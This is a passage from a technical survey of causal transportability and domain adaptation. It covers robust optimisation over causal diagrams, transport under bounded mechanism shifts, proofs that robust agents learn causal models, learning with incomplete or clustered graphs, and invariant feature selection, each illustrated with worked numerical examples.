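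Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) uses this search to train a predictor. Neural-TR constructs the worst target it can find for the current predictor and generates data from that target. CRO then retrains the predictor to minimise its highest error across all the datasets generated so far. The two steps alternate until new targets no longer raise the error by more than a small tolerance. If both steps find exact solutions and the source data are unlimited, the final predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error.

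The researchers tested CRO on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The classifier must decide whether a digit is at least 5. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed the colour mechanism to change in the target, so the search varied only how often each label receives each colour. The first round produced a target where green digits were almost always 5 or higher, and the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next target reversed the association. After training on both targets, the classifier ignored colour, and its worst-case error was 25%, the same as that of a classifier trained on grey images.

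Ordinary training had a worst-case error of 95% on this task. The error was 90% for group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest error among the source domains, and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label. These methods did not use the diagram, so the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing that colour might change.

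The simulation figures are less reliable as guarantees. The paper reports a worst-case error of 18% for the classifier that predicts the opposite of X, but the table above gives 96%. It also reports 5% for the classifier that uses only Z in the earlier problem with ten binary causes. But Z copies W one time in ten, and the diagram permits a target where W almost always contradicts the label, so the error can approach 10%. In both cases the neural search seems to have missed the true maximum, so a bound obtained this way can be too optimistic even when the diagram is correct.

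Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, apply CRO to representations from pretrained neural networks. They assume that a hidden variable U affects both the features and the label, and that the label's mechanism is the same everywhere. Any predictor then combines an inference about U with a prediction that uses U:

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u)

Their example is a panel whose members answer moral questions, where U stands for the members' values. Suppose 60% of the respondents to one question say yes. Two thirds of the respondents might be consequentialists, with 80% of the consequentialists and 20% of the others saying yes. Or values might make no difference, with 60% of each group saying yes. The source data fit both accounts, but for a panel made up entirely of consequentialists, the first account predicts that 80% will say yes and the second predicts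 60%.

CRO searches over such splits. To keep the search manageable, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that linear models on top of the pretrained representation can express both factors. On a version of Colored MNIST where the target reverses the link between colour and label, CRO was 76% accurate, while six standard methods were about 10% accurate. On PACS and OfficeHome, two image benchmarks where the label mechanism is only approximately constant, CRO was only competitive.

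### What functions and noise distributions add

A graph does not specify functions, so assuming linearity in a representation already goes beyond what the graph contains. Assumptions about functions allow three things that a graph and a shift set do not.

One case the graph does not settle is prediction outside the range of the source data. Suppose all the source weather stations lie below 1,500 metres and a target station lies at 3,000. The graph implies that the relation between altitude and temperature carries over, but there are no source data for estimating it at that height. If the relation is linear, and temperature falls from 15°C at sea level by 6.5°C per kilometre, the prediction for the target station is −4.5°C.

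A wrong function can fit the source well and still predict badly in the target. For example, suppose a drug's effect at dose d is 100d / (10 + d). Doses of 1 and 2 have effects of 9.1 and 16.7, and a straight line through these points predicts an effect of 153 at a dose of 20. The true effect at that dose is 67, and no dose can produce an effect above 100. With a little noise, nobody could tell the line from the curve using low doses alone.

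Functions also allow conclusions about individuals. Suppose that in a randomized trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The SCMs for these two cases have the same graph and predict the same results for every experiment, but they differ on whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment. If we assume that the treatment never harms anyone, the equal recovery rates imply that it never helps anyone either, so the patient would have recovered anyway.

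The third benefit is that the analyst can estimate a changed mechanism from few target cases. A table of the probability of a binary label for every combination of ten binary causes has 1,024 entries, while a logistic model with no interactions has 11 coefficients. The gain is even larger when the analyst knows the form of the change. In the earlier example with four features, an analyst who had only the graph had to discard the shifted laboratory reading. An analyst who also knows that the target's machine adds a constant can subtract the difference between the two hospitals' average readings and keep using the reading. With 100 target patients and no target labels, the expected error is about 0.34, compared with 0.50 without the reading.

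If the analyst assumes the wrong form of change, correcting the feature can lead to more error than discarding it. Suppose the new machine instead reports severity on a reversed scale. The average reading is still 0, so the analyst finds nothing to correct and keeps the old predictor, whose error rises to 1.67. The analyst could detect this mistake from unlabelled data, because the reading would now fall with exposure instead of rising. Assumptions about inputs or outcomes that nobody has observed can't be checked this way.

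### Transport through causal abstractions

A weaker kind of assumption limits how far a mechanism can move without specifying the change exactly. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* develops this for linear models with additive noise, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise term:

X = WX + U, and therefore X = (I − W)⁻¹U

Here X is the list of all variables, U is the list of noise terms, and I is the identity matrix. An entry of W gives the direct effect of one variable on another, and an entry of (I − W)⁻¹ gives the total effect along all causal paths. A change in one direct effect can therefore alter many total effects, but the analyst can bound how much they change.

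The analyst specifies which mechanisms may shift and how much each coefficient and the noise distribution in them may change. For example, if Y = X + noise in the source, the noise averages 0, and the coefficient of X can change by at most 0.2 and the average noise by at most 0.1, then setting X to 2 in the target gives an average Y between 1.5 and 2.5. This reasoning needs no data from the target. It also works for the s-bow arc, where no transport formula exists, because the limits exclude the extreme models that make the answer undetermined.

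The method, called TraCA, computes such intervals for many queries with a single map. It draws on causal abstraction theory, which studies when one causal model can stand in for another. The map transforms the shifted variables so that the source's results under each intervention resemble the target's. If an exact map exists, it transports every query, but several queries may each be transportable even when no single map works for all of them. When the target is unseen, TraCA chooses the map with the smallest worst-case mismatch over all permitted targets. The interval around each answer accounts for the remaining mismatch and for changes in the coefficients and noise.

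One test used the s-bow arc, with a target coefficient 0.5 higher than the source coefficient. When the researchers assumed that the two coefficients differed by at most 0.2, the interval for the average outcome under X = 1 ended at 1.72, below the true value of 1.80. When they instead assumed that the target coefficient was between 0.3 and 0.7 higher, the interval contained the true value but was 3.20 wide, which is large relative to 1.80.

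In the same test, the map improved on leaving the source unchanged only if the permitted range included the real shift. The intervals were less sensitive to a wrong expectation, because expecting a larger change also makes them wider. They still contained the true values when the expected change was a decrease of 0.5, but not when no change was expected. Wrongly expecting a small change was therefore more dangerous than wrongly expecting a large one.

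In a second test, the researchers gave the method no target data and evaluated it on 100 simulated targets for each size of shift. When shifts were small, leaving the source answers unchanged worked best. With the largest shifts, the best map reduced the average mismatch by only 3.5%, and the map trained for shifts of that size did no better than leaving the source answers unchanged. The method's practical value is therefore mostly in its intervals. The simulated data were linear, so these tests show the effect of wrong limits but not of a wrong functional form. If the true functions are curved, the intervals may miss the answer even when the limits on the coefficients seem generous.

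### Does success across domains require a causal model?

So far, the analyst has supplied the causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a learner that performs well across a large enough family of domains must have acquired such knowledge, however it was trained. Transportability theory cannot establish this because it covers only learners whose assumptions are all causal, while neural networks can exploit other regularities.

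In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Prediction is a special case in which the decision is a guess at the label and better guesses have higher utility. Regret has the same meaning as in the bandit problem, with expected utility in place of total reward.

The domains differ by local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. Random mixtures of these are also allowed, such as one intervention in 30% of cases and another in the rest. The agent is told which change has occurred, but it cannot retrain.

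The theorem states that for almost all such tasks, the best decisions across this whole family determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model. The error in this model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and its graph may be missing weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also proved that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

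The model is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph and the distribution of each variable given its direct causes. It can predict the effects of interventions, but it contains less information than a full SCM because it does not specify the functions needed to answer questions about individuals.

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp is lit, without seeing the lamp or the switch, and gets one point for a correct guess. We tell it that the switch is on, and it guesses that the lamp is off. We then tell it that someone has forced the lamp on in a fraction m of cases, and gradually raise m. If the agent starts to guess "lit" at m = 2/7, it is acting as if the lamp lights 30% of the time when the switch is on, because 2/7 + (5/7) × 0.3 = 1/2. If we repeat this with the switch off and the change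 comes at m = 4/9, the implied figure is 10%. The two figures differ, so the model has an arrow from the switch to the lamp, and the figures give the strength of the effect.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect any environmental variable that influences the utility. This holds for most prediction tasks but not for a robot that moves objects.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise one fixed decision would work everywhere and reveal nothing.
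- The variables take finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe all of them.
- The utility function is known.

"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average, and so never affects the best decision.

Adapting to one fixed target requires much less causal knowledge. Suppose 30% of people have Y = 1, and a binary feature X agrees with Y 90% of the time. We cannot tell from the source data whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If the target differs only in that Y = 1 is somewhat more common, guessing that Y equals X can be the best rule under either graph. An agent that does well on this target might therefore not know which variable causes the other.

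In another domain, someone sets X to 1 for everybody. If X causes Y, 79% of people in this domain have Y = 1, and the agent should guess 1. If Y causes X, the figure remains 30%, and the agent should guess 0. An agent can guess correctly in both cases only if it behaves as if it knows the causal direction. Each intervention added to the family of domains rules out more causal models in this way, whereas a single target domain may rule out almost none. The theorem is therefore consistent with the success of invariant feature sets, which ensure good predictions under particular shifts without identifying the whole graph.

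Richens and Everitt conclude that a domain adaptation algorithm can guarantee low regret under every local intervention only if its training data and built-in assumptions are enough to identify the causal model. In the example with X and Y, labelled source data alone is not enough. Unlabelled target data can help, because if an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X, then Y must cause X.

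The theorem concerns the information in an agent's decisions. It does not imply that a neural network stores anything resembling a graph, or that training will produce such an agent. When the available data cannot identify the causal model, no training method can provide the full guarantee.

Later work extends the claim to other kinds of agent. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that robust agents learn causal models "even under mediation", meaning when their decisions do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues, makes a related argument for agents that can pursue many goals. For agents robust to a smaller family of shifts, Richens and Everitt expect that part of the causal model can still be recovered, but leave open how much.

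## The cost of a causal graph, and working with an incomplete one

Transport formulas, stable feature sets and worst-case bounds all start from a causal graph that an analyst has to draw. Ten variables form 45 pairs. For each pair, the analyst must decide whether there is an arrow and which way it points, and then whether a hidden confounder affects both variables. The analyst must also decide, for each of the ten variables, whether its mechanism may differ in the target, which brings the total to 100 judgements. In general, n variables require n² judgements, so twenty variables require 400.

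The conclusions can be false if the graph omits a necessary mark, whereas an unnecessary mark only weakens them. The analyst therefore has to justify leaving an arrow out more than putting one in. According to *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects to a target* (2016), investigators must include every path between the selection node and the outcome that they cannot rule out using timing or expert knowledge.

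Published graphs seldom come with such a justification. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health research* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 234 health studies that used causal graphs and found that only 62% made a graph available. The graphs had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a graph of that size leaves 37 pairs without an arrow.

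*Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 more recent graphs. Only 11 came with published evidence for their arrows, and only 11 with a report that experts had helped. In 39 cases, the researchers adjusted for a different set of variables from the one their graph implied. Poor reporting leaves readers unable to check the graphs, though the graphs may still be right. They were also used only to find confounders within a study, and a transport study needs the judgements about shifts as well.

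An analyst could ask a language model to propose the arrows, since the medical literature covers many of them. The shift set is harder to get this way because it depends on local facts, such as whether a particular hospital has replaced its laboratory equipment.

### Measuring the variables and estimating the formula

Even with a correct graph, researchers have to measure the target quantities in the transport formula. The formula for the cholesterol drug needs P*(z | x), the distribution of cholesterol among people in the target who take the drug. Estimating a proportion to within five percentage points takes about 385 people. If one person in ten takes the drug and the researchers can't tell in advance who does, they have to examine about 3,850 people to find that many. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* points out that even a transportable query can't be evaluated if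 nobody has sampled the target. In practice, measurements are often missing. Deng and Du found 19 cases where researchers failed to adjust for every confounder in their own graph, and missing data explained 15 of them.

Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of data. A table for ten binary parents has 1,024 cells, so 5,000 records spread evenly would give about five per cell, and a proportion estimated from five records has a standard error of up to 0.22. Real records are rarely spread so evenly. If each parent is present in 20% of patients, independently of the others, more than half of the cells will probably contain no records.

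Weighting estimators avoid filling in the table. They weight each source record by the frequency of its features in the target divided by their frequency in the source. In the Los Angeles trial, 20% of participants were old, compared with 60% of New Yorkers, so each old participant gets a weight of 3 and each young one a weight of 0.5. The weighted average effect is 0.28, the same as the transport formula gives. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 participants weighted like this are only about as informative as 500 with equal weights. It also requires overlap, because no weights could make up for a trial with no old participants.

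The true weights are unknown in practice, as *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (2024) notes, so analysts must estimate them. They can fit a model, such as a logistic one, that predicts which population a record comes from. *A Calibration Approach to Transportability and Data-Fusion with Observational Data* (2020) instead chooses weights that make selected averages in the source equal those in the target. If the target patients have an average age of 50 and 40% of them smoke, the same will be true of the weighted source patients. Matching the average age is not enough if the treatment effect isn't linear in age, because an average of 50 could describe a population of fifty-year-olds or an even mix of people aged 20 and 80.

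Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model of the outcome, and with enough data they give the right answer if either part is correct. Lal, Zheng and Ejdemyr (2023), in *A Framework for Generalization and Transportation of Causal Estimates Under Covariate Shift*, provide an open-source package for such estimators. Long formulas with nested sums are harder to compute. *A Weighted Resampling Framework for Causal Transportability* (2026) proposes handling them by using weights to generate artificial records that approximate the target under an intervention. A standard learning method can then train on them.

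All of these estimators reduce errors that come from limited data. None of them can correct a formula that comes from the wrong graph.

### A missing selection node

In the infection and fever example, half of the patients at each hospital have the infection, but fewer infected patients have a fever at the target hospital because many have already taken a fever-reducing drug. This time the analyst doesn't know about the drug, so they draw no selection node pointing at fever. The diagram then implies that the source predictor works unchanged in the target.

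| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with the symptom | 90% | 60% |
| Healthy patients with the symptom | 10% | 10% |
| All patients with the symptom | 50% | 35% |
| Probability of disease with the symptom | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Probability of disease without the symptom | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The predictor is nearly right for patients with the symptom, but it underestimates the risk for everyone else by a factor of three. Of 1,000 target patients, 650 don't have the symptom, and the analyst expects 65 of them to be sick when 200 are. More source data would make the estimate of 0.10 more precise but would not correct it.

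Unlabelled target data would show that something has changed, because the symptom appears in 35% of patients and not 50%, but not what has changed. If the analyst concludes that the disease has become rarer, a prevalence of 31% fits the data perfectly, but the estimated risk without the symptom falls to 0.05, which makes the prediction worse. A second symptom could help to separate the two explanations if the analyst is right that its mechanism is the same in both hospitals, because it should then become less common only if the disease has.

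Some shifts can't be detected from unlabelled data. If the symptom appeared in 60% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones in the target, half of all patients would have it, as in the source, but the risk for patients without the symptom would be 0.40. A few labelled patients can reveal the original mistake. Among 20 target patients without the symptom, about six would be sick, while the analyst expects two.

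Other mistakes in a diagram also differ in how easily data can reveal them:

| Mistake | Data that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| No mark between two variables with a direct link | Source data, if the diagram implies an independence that does not hold |
| An arrow that points the wrong way | Source data, but only if reversing the arrow changes the implied independences |
| A missing confounder between two variables that an arrow already joins | Usually only an experiment |
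| A missing selection node on a feature whose direct causes are all features | Unlabelled data from both domains |
| A missing selection node on the label or one of its effects | Labelled target data |

For example, we can use labelled records from the source hospital to test whether smoking and coughing are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, as the graph R → Y → C implies. With a small sample, the test may still miss a weak direct effect.

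### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

Analysts who cannot draw the whole graph can try to learn part of it from data. Suppose a clinic predicts depression from insomnia and caffeine use. All three are related in its records, but depression and caffeine use are independent given insomnia. If there are no hidden confounders, three graphs fit:

- depression → insomnia → caffeine use
- caffeine use → insomnia → depression
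- caffeine use ← insomnia → depression

Each graph is medically plausible, and they all imply the same independences, which puts them in the same Markov equivalence class. Independence tests cannot tell them apart, however many records the clinic has.

A second clinic differs only in what determines how much caffeine people use. We can check each set of features against each graph, asking whether the label has the same distribution given those features in both clinics:

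| Features | Depression → insomnia → caffeine | Caffeine → insomnia → depression | Insomnia causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caffeine use | No | Yes | No |
| Insomnia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The predictor that uses insomnia is therefore safe even though nobody knows the direction of any arrow. Allowing for hidden confounders would add graphs to the class, but the predictor is stable in those too.

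For other questions, the answer depends on which graph is correct. Suppose a third of patients have insomnia, and 40% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the others. The overall rate of depression is 20%. If a treatment cured everyone's insomnia, the rate would stay at 20% under the first graph and fall to 10% under the other two. Prediction also becomes harder if the mechanism of insomnia shifts, because no set of features is then stable in all three graphs. But if the records show that insomnia always began before depression, the first graph is impossible, and insomnia is a safe feature again. Without such knowledge, we can still derive a candidate predictor from each graph and compare them on labelled target data.

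With more variables, listing the whole class becomes impractical. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) summarises the class in one diagram that allows for hidden confounders. Each end of a line has an arrowhead or a tail if every member of the class has that same mark there, and a circle otherwise. In *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) study which causal effects can be computed from a PAG without choosing one graph from the class.

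*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) uses PAGs to build predictors for new hospitals. It pools data from several hospitals, includes the hospital as a variable, and learns a PAG from independence tests. This assumes that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. The analyst then declares which mechanisms may shift, and the method searches for a predictor that is stable in every graph the PAG represents. Like graph surgery, it sometimes succeeds when no useful set of features is invariant.

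The analyst has to keep the shift set on a list separate from the graph, because selection nodes added to the graph cannot help show that an arrow is free of hidden confounding. The rules for showing this rely on certain neighbours of the variable where the arrow starts, and an added selection node does not count as one of them.

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method by predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals. They added an artificial feature, the time of day of laboratory tests, whose relation to mortality reversed between Hospital 1 and Hospital 3. The learned PAG allowed shifts in 12 variables. The researchers compared three models trained at Hospital 1. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived:

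| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every feature | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Stable to shifts in test time and admission type | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Stable to shifts in all 12 variables | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guarding against every possible shift reduced accuracy far more than the shifts themselves did. The second model did better because the researchers judged that changes in patients' physiology should affect predictions of risk, but administrative practices should not. They could infer from the data which mechanisms might have changed, but not which changes to guard against. The test was also easier than a real deployment, because the researchers learned the PAG from all three hospitals, including the two where they tested the models.

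A predictor for an unseen hospital has to work in every graph of the class, because there will be no chance to correct it. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study an agent that can correct itself, because it repeatedly chooses interventions and observes the reward. Their algorithm therefore keeps every set of variables that could be the best to intervene on in at least one graph of the class, and the agent learns which of them works by trying them.

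### Graphs over groups of variables

An analyst can also reduce the number of judgements by treating several variables as one. If ten variables form four groups, the count falls from 100 to 16. Of the published graphs Tennant and colleagues reviewed, 17% contained at least one such group.

A grouped graph stands for many detailed ones. For example, an arrow from one group of three variables to another group of three means that at least one of the nine possible arrows from the first group's variables to the second's exists, which allows 511 combinations. *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) contrasts the naive method of checking every compatible graph with reasoning directly on the grouped graph. Assaad (2025), in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs*, proved that the do-calculus works directly on grouped graphs for the effect of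 one whole group on another. It is sound and complete for this task when every group has more than one member or the group sizes are unknown.

Grouping can hide an answer that the detailed graph would give. Suppose a vitamin supplement raises blood levels of the vitamin, and those levels affect nothing else. Kidney function affects survival. Wealth, which nobody recorded, makes people more likely to take the supplement and to have healthy kidneys. No path of arrows leads from the supplement to survival, so the detailed graph implies that the supplement has no effect on survival.

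Now suppose the analyst groups vitamin level and kidney function as "blood results". The grouped graph has a path from the supplement through blood results to survival, and wealth confounds the link between the supplement and blood results. The analyst can no longer compute the supplement's effect on survival from the records.

Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, study when this happens. If grouping creates no cycles, any formula the grouped graph gives for an effect on variables outside the group is also correct for the detailed graph. But if the grouped graph gives no formula, the grouping alone may be the reason. They show that this cannot happen if, for example, every direct cause of the group can reach every direct effect along arrows inside the group, and no hidden confounder links the group to an outside variable.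 The blood results fail the first condition because no arrow leads from vitamin level to kidney function, and the second because wealth is such a confounder.

In a demonstration about sleep medication, Nykänen and colleagues merged seven variables into one without losing any answers about the effects they were studying. However, they used the detailed graph to check their conditions for merging. An analyst who groups variables because the details are unknown can trust a formula from the grouped graph, but if that graph yields no formula, the analyst can't tell whether the detailed graph would.

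### Knowing only what comes before what

People often know that one variable influences another without knowing the steps in between. For example, smoking causes cancer, but a direct arrow from smoking to cancer is wrong if the graph also includes the biological changes through which smoking acts. Knowing that one variable is a direct or indirect cause of another is called ancestral knowledge. It can be partial, and much of it comes from timing, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one.

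In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) added ancestral knowledge to causal foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many synthetic datasets from known SCMs. Given a new dataset and an intervention, such a network predicts the distribution of the outcome without further training. It implicitly averages over all the causal models that could have produced the data.

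Averaging over causal graphs can give an answer that no single graph supports. Suppose T and Y both average zero, and Y is 0.25T plus noise. Setting T to 4 should give an average Y of 1 if T causes Y, and 0 if Y causes T. If the data fit both directions equally well and each gets half the weight, the average prediction is 0.5.

In the version by Reuter and colleagues, the user fills in a table with 1 where one variable is known to cause another, −1 where it is known not to, and 0 where this is unknown. The network is a transformer, which uses attention to weight the other variables when it processes each one. The method adds a learned bonus to the attention given to a variable's known causes and subtracts a penalty from the attention given to its known non-causes. A second, smaller network encodes the whole table.

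The extra knowledge improved predictions on synthetic data only slightly, which the researchers attribute to the small causal effects in that data. The improvement shrank gradually as they replaced more entries with 0. Entries with the wrong causal direction did much more harm, so leaving an uncertain entry at 0 is safer than guessing.

The gains were larger on benchmarks that combine real features with simulated outcomes. With a table that encodes only the absence of hidden confounding between treatment and outcome, the relative error in the average treatment effect fell from 0.67 to 0.49 on one dataset, from 0.46 to 0.17 on another and from 0.99 to 0.70 on a third. On a fourth, where the treated and untreated groups were very unequal in size, the error rose from 0.98 to 1.09. CausalPFN, a model trained specifically for problems without hidden confounding, did best overall on these benchmarks.

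The method covers only part of the domain adaptation problem. It assumes there are no hidden variables, and its table describes a single population, so the user cannot enter a shift set.

### Transport without a graph

In *Transportability without Graphs*, Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026) replace the graph with more data. They assume that the target hospital has records of a treatment, its outcome and various features measured before treatment, and that researchers have measured the same variables in a randomized trial in another population. Neither dataset alone is enough to establish the treatment's effect in the target, because the hospital's records may be confounded and the trial's result may not hold for the hospital's patients.

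The method looks for a set of features Z that solves both problems. Z must be S-admissible, so that the trial results given Z hold in the target. It must also block every path that links treatment and outcome through an arrow into the treatment, so that the hospital's records given Z are free of confounding. Lelova and colleagues call this an s-admissible backdoor set. For any such set,

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

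The trial supplies the left side and the hospital's records supply the right, so the equation can be tested without a graph.

The test compares two hypotheses. If Z is valid, the hospital's records should predict the trial results. If Z is not valid, the records don't help predict them, and any recovery rate in the trial is equally likely in advance. Suppose 70 of 100 treated patients with a particular value of Z recovered at the hospital. If 7 of 10 similar patients recovered in the trial, this result is 2.8 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The method initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, so this result raises the probability that Z is valid to 74%. If only 2 of the 10 recovered, that probability would fall to 3%. The full calculation combines the evidence from all values of Z and of the treatment. For continuous features, it uses logistic regression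 and random sampling instead of counts.

Testing every subset of ten features would take 1,024 such calculations. Lelova and colleagues proved that if any valid set exists, there is one inside the Markov blanket of the outcome, so the search can ignore all other features. It starts with the empty set, adds or removes the feature that most improves the prediction of the trial results at each step, and stops when no change helps. If the final set has a probability above one half of being valid, the method combines both datasets to estimate the effect; otherwise it returns no estimate. For discrete data, the probability converges to 1 for valid sets and 0 for invalid ones as both datasets grow.

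This guarantee requires that two biases never cancel exactly. Suppose that, for some value of Z, the treatment cures 50% of patients in the trial and would cure 70% in the target. If doctors at the target hospital mostly give it to sicker patients, only 50% of those treated there might recover. Both datasets would then show the same recovery rate, so the method would accept Z and estimate the target's cure rate as 50% instead of 70%.

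Without a graph, an analyst also misses some correct answers. If the hospital's records are confounded but the trial's result carries over, an analyst with a graph could use the trial. The method returns nothing in this case because the two datasets disagree. Only the source population was randomized, so the disagreement could come from confounding or from a difference between the populations. For the same reason, the method doesn't locate the selection nodes.

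Lelova and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 5,000 hospital records and between 50 and 300 trial participants. When the full set of features was valid, the method's predictions were as good as those from the hospital records alone and better than those from the trial alone. When one feature introduced bias, the method left it out and outperformed every estimator that used all the features.

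A harder test used data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, where the treatment was an email and the outcome was spending. The researchers added a bias of 60 dollars to the outcomes of one subgroup of treated customers, so that no valid set existed. They counted how often the method correctly rejected the full set of features in 20 runs, and compared it with an existing statistical test at its strictest setting:

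| Trial records | Larger subgroup, new method | Smaller subgroup, new method | Smaller subgroup, existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| 300 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The larger subgroup, defined by one feature, made up 29% of customers, and the smaller made up 15%. The method compares the datasets as a whole, so good agreement for most customers can outweigh a large error for a few.

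It also often failed to detect that important features were missing. In a simulation with nine features, the researchers hid the two whose distributions differed between the populations, which left no valid set. The method should have returned nothing, but this happened in only 2 of 20 runs with 300 trial participants, 9 of 20 with 1,000 and 5 of 20 with 2,000. In the other runs, its predictions were about as accurate as those of the best alternative, possibly because the hidden features had little influence on the outcome.

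## Finding stable features from several source domains without a graph

Labelled data from several source domains can partly replace a causal graph. Suppose several hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, but one set of features has the same relation to the diagnosis in all of them. Comparing the hospitals tests whether that relation is stable, without requiring the analyst to draw a graph or list the mechanisms that differ. The analyst still needs sources that differ in the right ways, and a reason to believe that whatever stayed the same across them will also stay the same in the target.

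### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a procedure that uses such differences to find the direct causes of the label. If the label's own mechanism is the same in every domain and no hidden confounder affects the label, its direct causes are an invariant set. The procedure looks for every set that could be the right one:

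1. Take each subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. Test whether the label has the same relation to that subset in every source domain.
3. Keep the subsets that pass.
4. Return only the features that appear in all of the subsets kept.

The simpler of their two tests fits one linear regression to the pooled data. A subset fails if the regression's errors have a different mean or variance in one domain than in the others.

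In the earlier example with four features, exposure X1 causes severity, and severity affects the laboratory reading X2, symptom score X3 and triage grade X4. Suppose two source hospitals differ in their patients' average exposure and in how their laboratory machines are calibrated. With unlimited data, two of the 16 subsets pass, {X1} and {X1, X3}. X1 is the only feature in both, and it is the only direct cause of severity.

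If each test has a 5% error rate, then with probability at least 95% every feature returned is a direct cause. The set of true causes fails its test at most 5% of the time, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing sets contains only true causes, so testing many subsets doesn't weaken the guarantee. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the domains.

Taking the intersection also often makes the answer empty or too small. If the two hospitals differ only in their laboratory machines, severity has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. A cause appears in the answer only if every subset without it fails, so the domains must differ in ways that affect the label, and by enough for the tests to detect. Small samples let more subsets pass, which tends to shrink the answer. If two features are nearly copies of each other,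 subsets with either one may pass, and the procedure returns neither. With a single source domain, the procedure returns no features.

Adding more varied domains helps, but the number of subsets is a separate obstacle. Forty features have about a trillion subsets.

### Keeping the most predictive stable set

An empty answer avoids false claims about causes, but it is useless for prediction. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) run similar tests, but their last step is to keep the passing subset with the lowest prediction error on held-out source data. In the example this is {X1, X3}, since the symptom score is a stable effect of the label and improves the prediction. The method makes the same choice when the hospitals differ only in their laboratory machines. If all the sources are identical, it uses every feature.

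The method assumes that some subset of features has the same relation to the label in every source, and that this relation also holds in the target. Only the first assumption can be tested with source data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that, if both hold, the predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error over all targets that preserve the relation.

The predictor with the lowest worst-case error may not have the lowest average error. Let Y = X + noise and Z = γY + noise, where X and both noise terms are standard normal and γ differs between domains. Predicting from X alone gives a mean squared error of 1 in every domain. A predictor trained on sources with γ = 1 also uses Z, and its error is 0.5 while γ stays at 1. If γ varies across targets with mean 1 and variance v, this predictor's average error is 0.5 + v/2, so discarding Z is better on average only when v exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla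 and colleagues proved that when γ averages zero, pooling the sources and using every feature is never better on average than using the invariant set.

The main weakness is that testing for invariance across the sources cannot detect a mechanism that first changes in the target. Suppose the source hospitals differ in exposure but all use the same laboratory machine. Every subset that includes exposure passes the test, so the method keeps the laboratory reading. If the target's machine reads 3 points too high, the error quadruples, as in the earlier example. Invariant causal prediction would have returned only exposure, which is safe in this case, but that predictor also fails if exposure affects severity differently in the target.

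### Proving that a set transfers

In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018) require stronger evidence before using a set of features. Their method uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but does not need the graph or a list of the variables that each change of domain affects.

For example, suppose a laboratory gives ordinary mice different doses of a drug, chosen at random, and measures their iron level, red cell count and blood oxygen. The target domain consists of mice with one gene knocked out, and nobody has counted their red cells. The ordinary mice show three things:

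- The dose is related to the red cell count.
- Among mice with the same iron level, the dose and the count are unrelated.
- Among mice with the same count, the dose and blood oxygen are unrelated.

Nothing about a mouse can influence its dose, so the dose must affect the count through iron. If the count affected iron, or a hidden variable affected both, iron would be a collider, and holding it fixed would relate the dose to the count. Oxygen does not affect the count, because if it did, the count would be a collider between iron and oxygen, and the third relation would not hold. So if the knockout does not act on the red cell count directly, it can affect the count only through iron, and a predictor that uses iron alone is safe.

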